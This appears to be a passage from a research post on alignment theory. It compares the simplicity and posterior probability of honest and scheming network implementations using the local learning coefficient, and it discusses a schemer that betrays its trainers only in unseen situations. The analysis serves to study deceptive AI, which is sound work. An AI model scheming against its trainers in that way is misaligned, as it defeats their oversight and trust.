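If goals are internal mechanisms, the measure has to work at the level of algorithms. Two networks could behave alike on every input and still have different goals. For example, one could have the goal of getting gold and a competent planner, while the other has the reverse goal and a planner that does the opposite of what that goal favors. The measure could give these networks different scores, but it must give the same score to networks that differ only in the order of their neurons, because they have the same mechanism. Even then, a score for the whole algorithm wouldn't be a score for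 the goal, since two networks might have the same goal and different planners.

### One distribution, two scores

A single probability distribution over weights can score both algorithms and functions. An algorithm's score is the negative logarithm of its probability, and a function's score is the negative logarithm of the total probability of all the algorithms that compute it. We can easily calculate function scores from algorithm scores, but we can't recover the separate probabilities from their total.

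A similar rule applies to the local learning coefficient, λ. The λ of a whole set of equally good weights is the lowest λ of any point in the set, a result Murfet and Troiani use. Suppose one honest function has two implementations, with λs of 3 and 5, and the only implementation of a schemer's function has a λ of 4. The honest function then has a λ of 3, so it is simpler than the schemer's. With a million examples, and other things being equal, it is also about a million times as probable. But the honest implementation with a λ of 5 is only about a millionth as probable as the schemer's. A reductionist would say that honesty is simpler here. Someone who thinks the two implementations contain different goals would say that one honest goal is simpler than the schemer's and the other is more complex.

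The same approach deals with the conflict over inputs. We can use the training data to determine how much each network counts, and a wider set of inputs to sort the networks into groups. Inputs from outside training then affect only which group a network belongs to. For a Bayesian learner, the probability of a group is the total posterior probability of the weight settings in it. For real training, we would need the probability that the optimizer reaches the group.

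This approach doesn't determine which networks belong in the same group. A reductionist has to decide which scenarios count as possible, and that decision determines whether a schemer that would betray its trainers only in a situation that never arises belongs in the honest group. Someone who identifies goals with mechanisms needs a test of whether two networks contain the same mechanism, and current methods can't provide one for large models.
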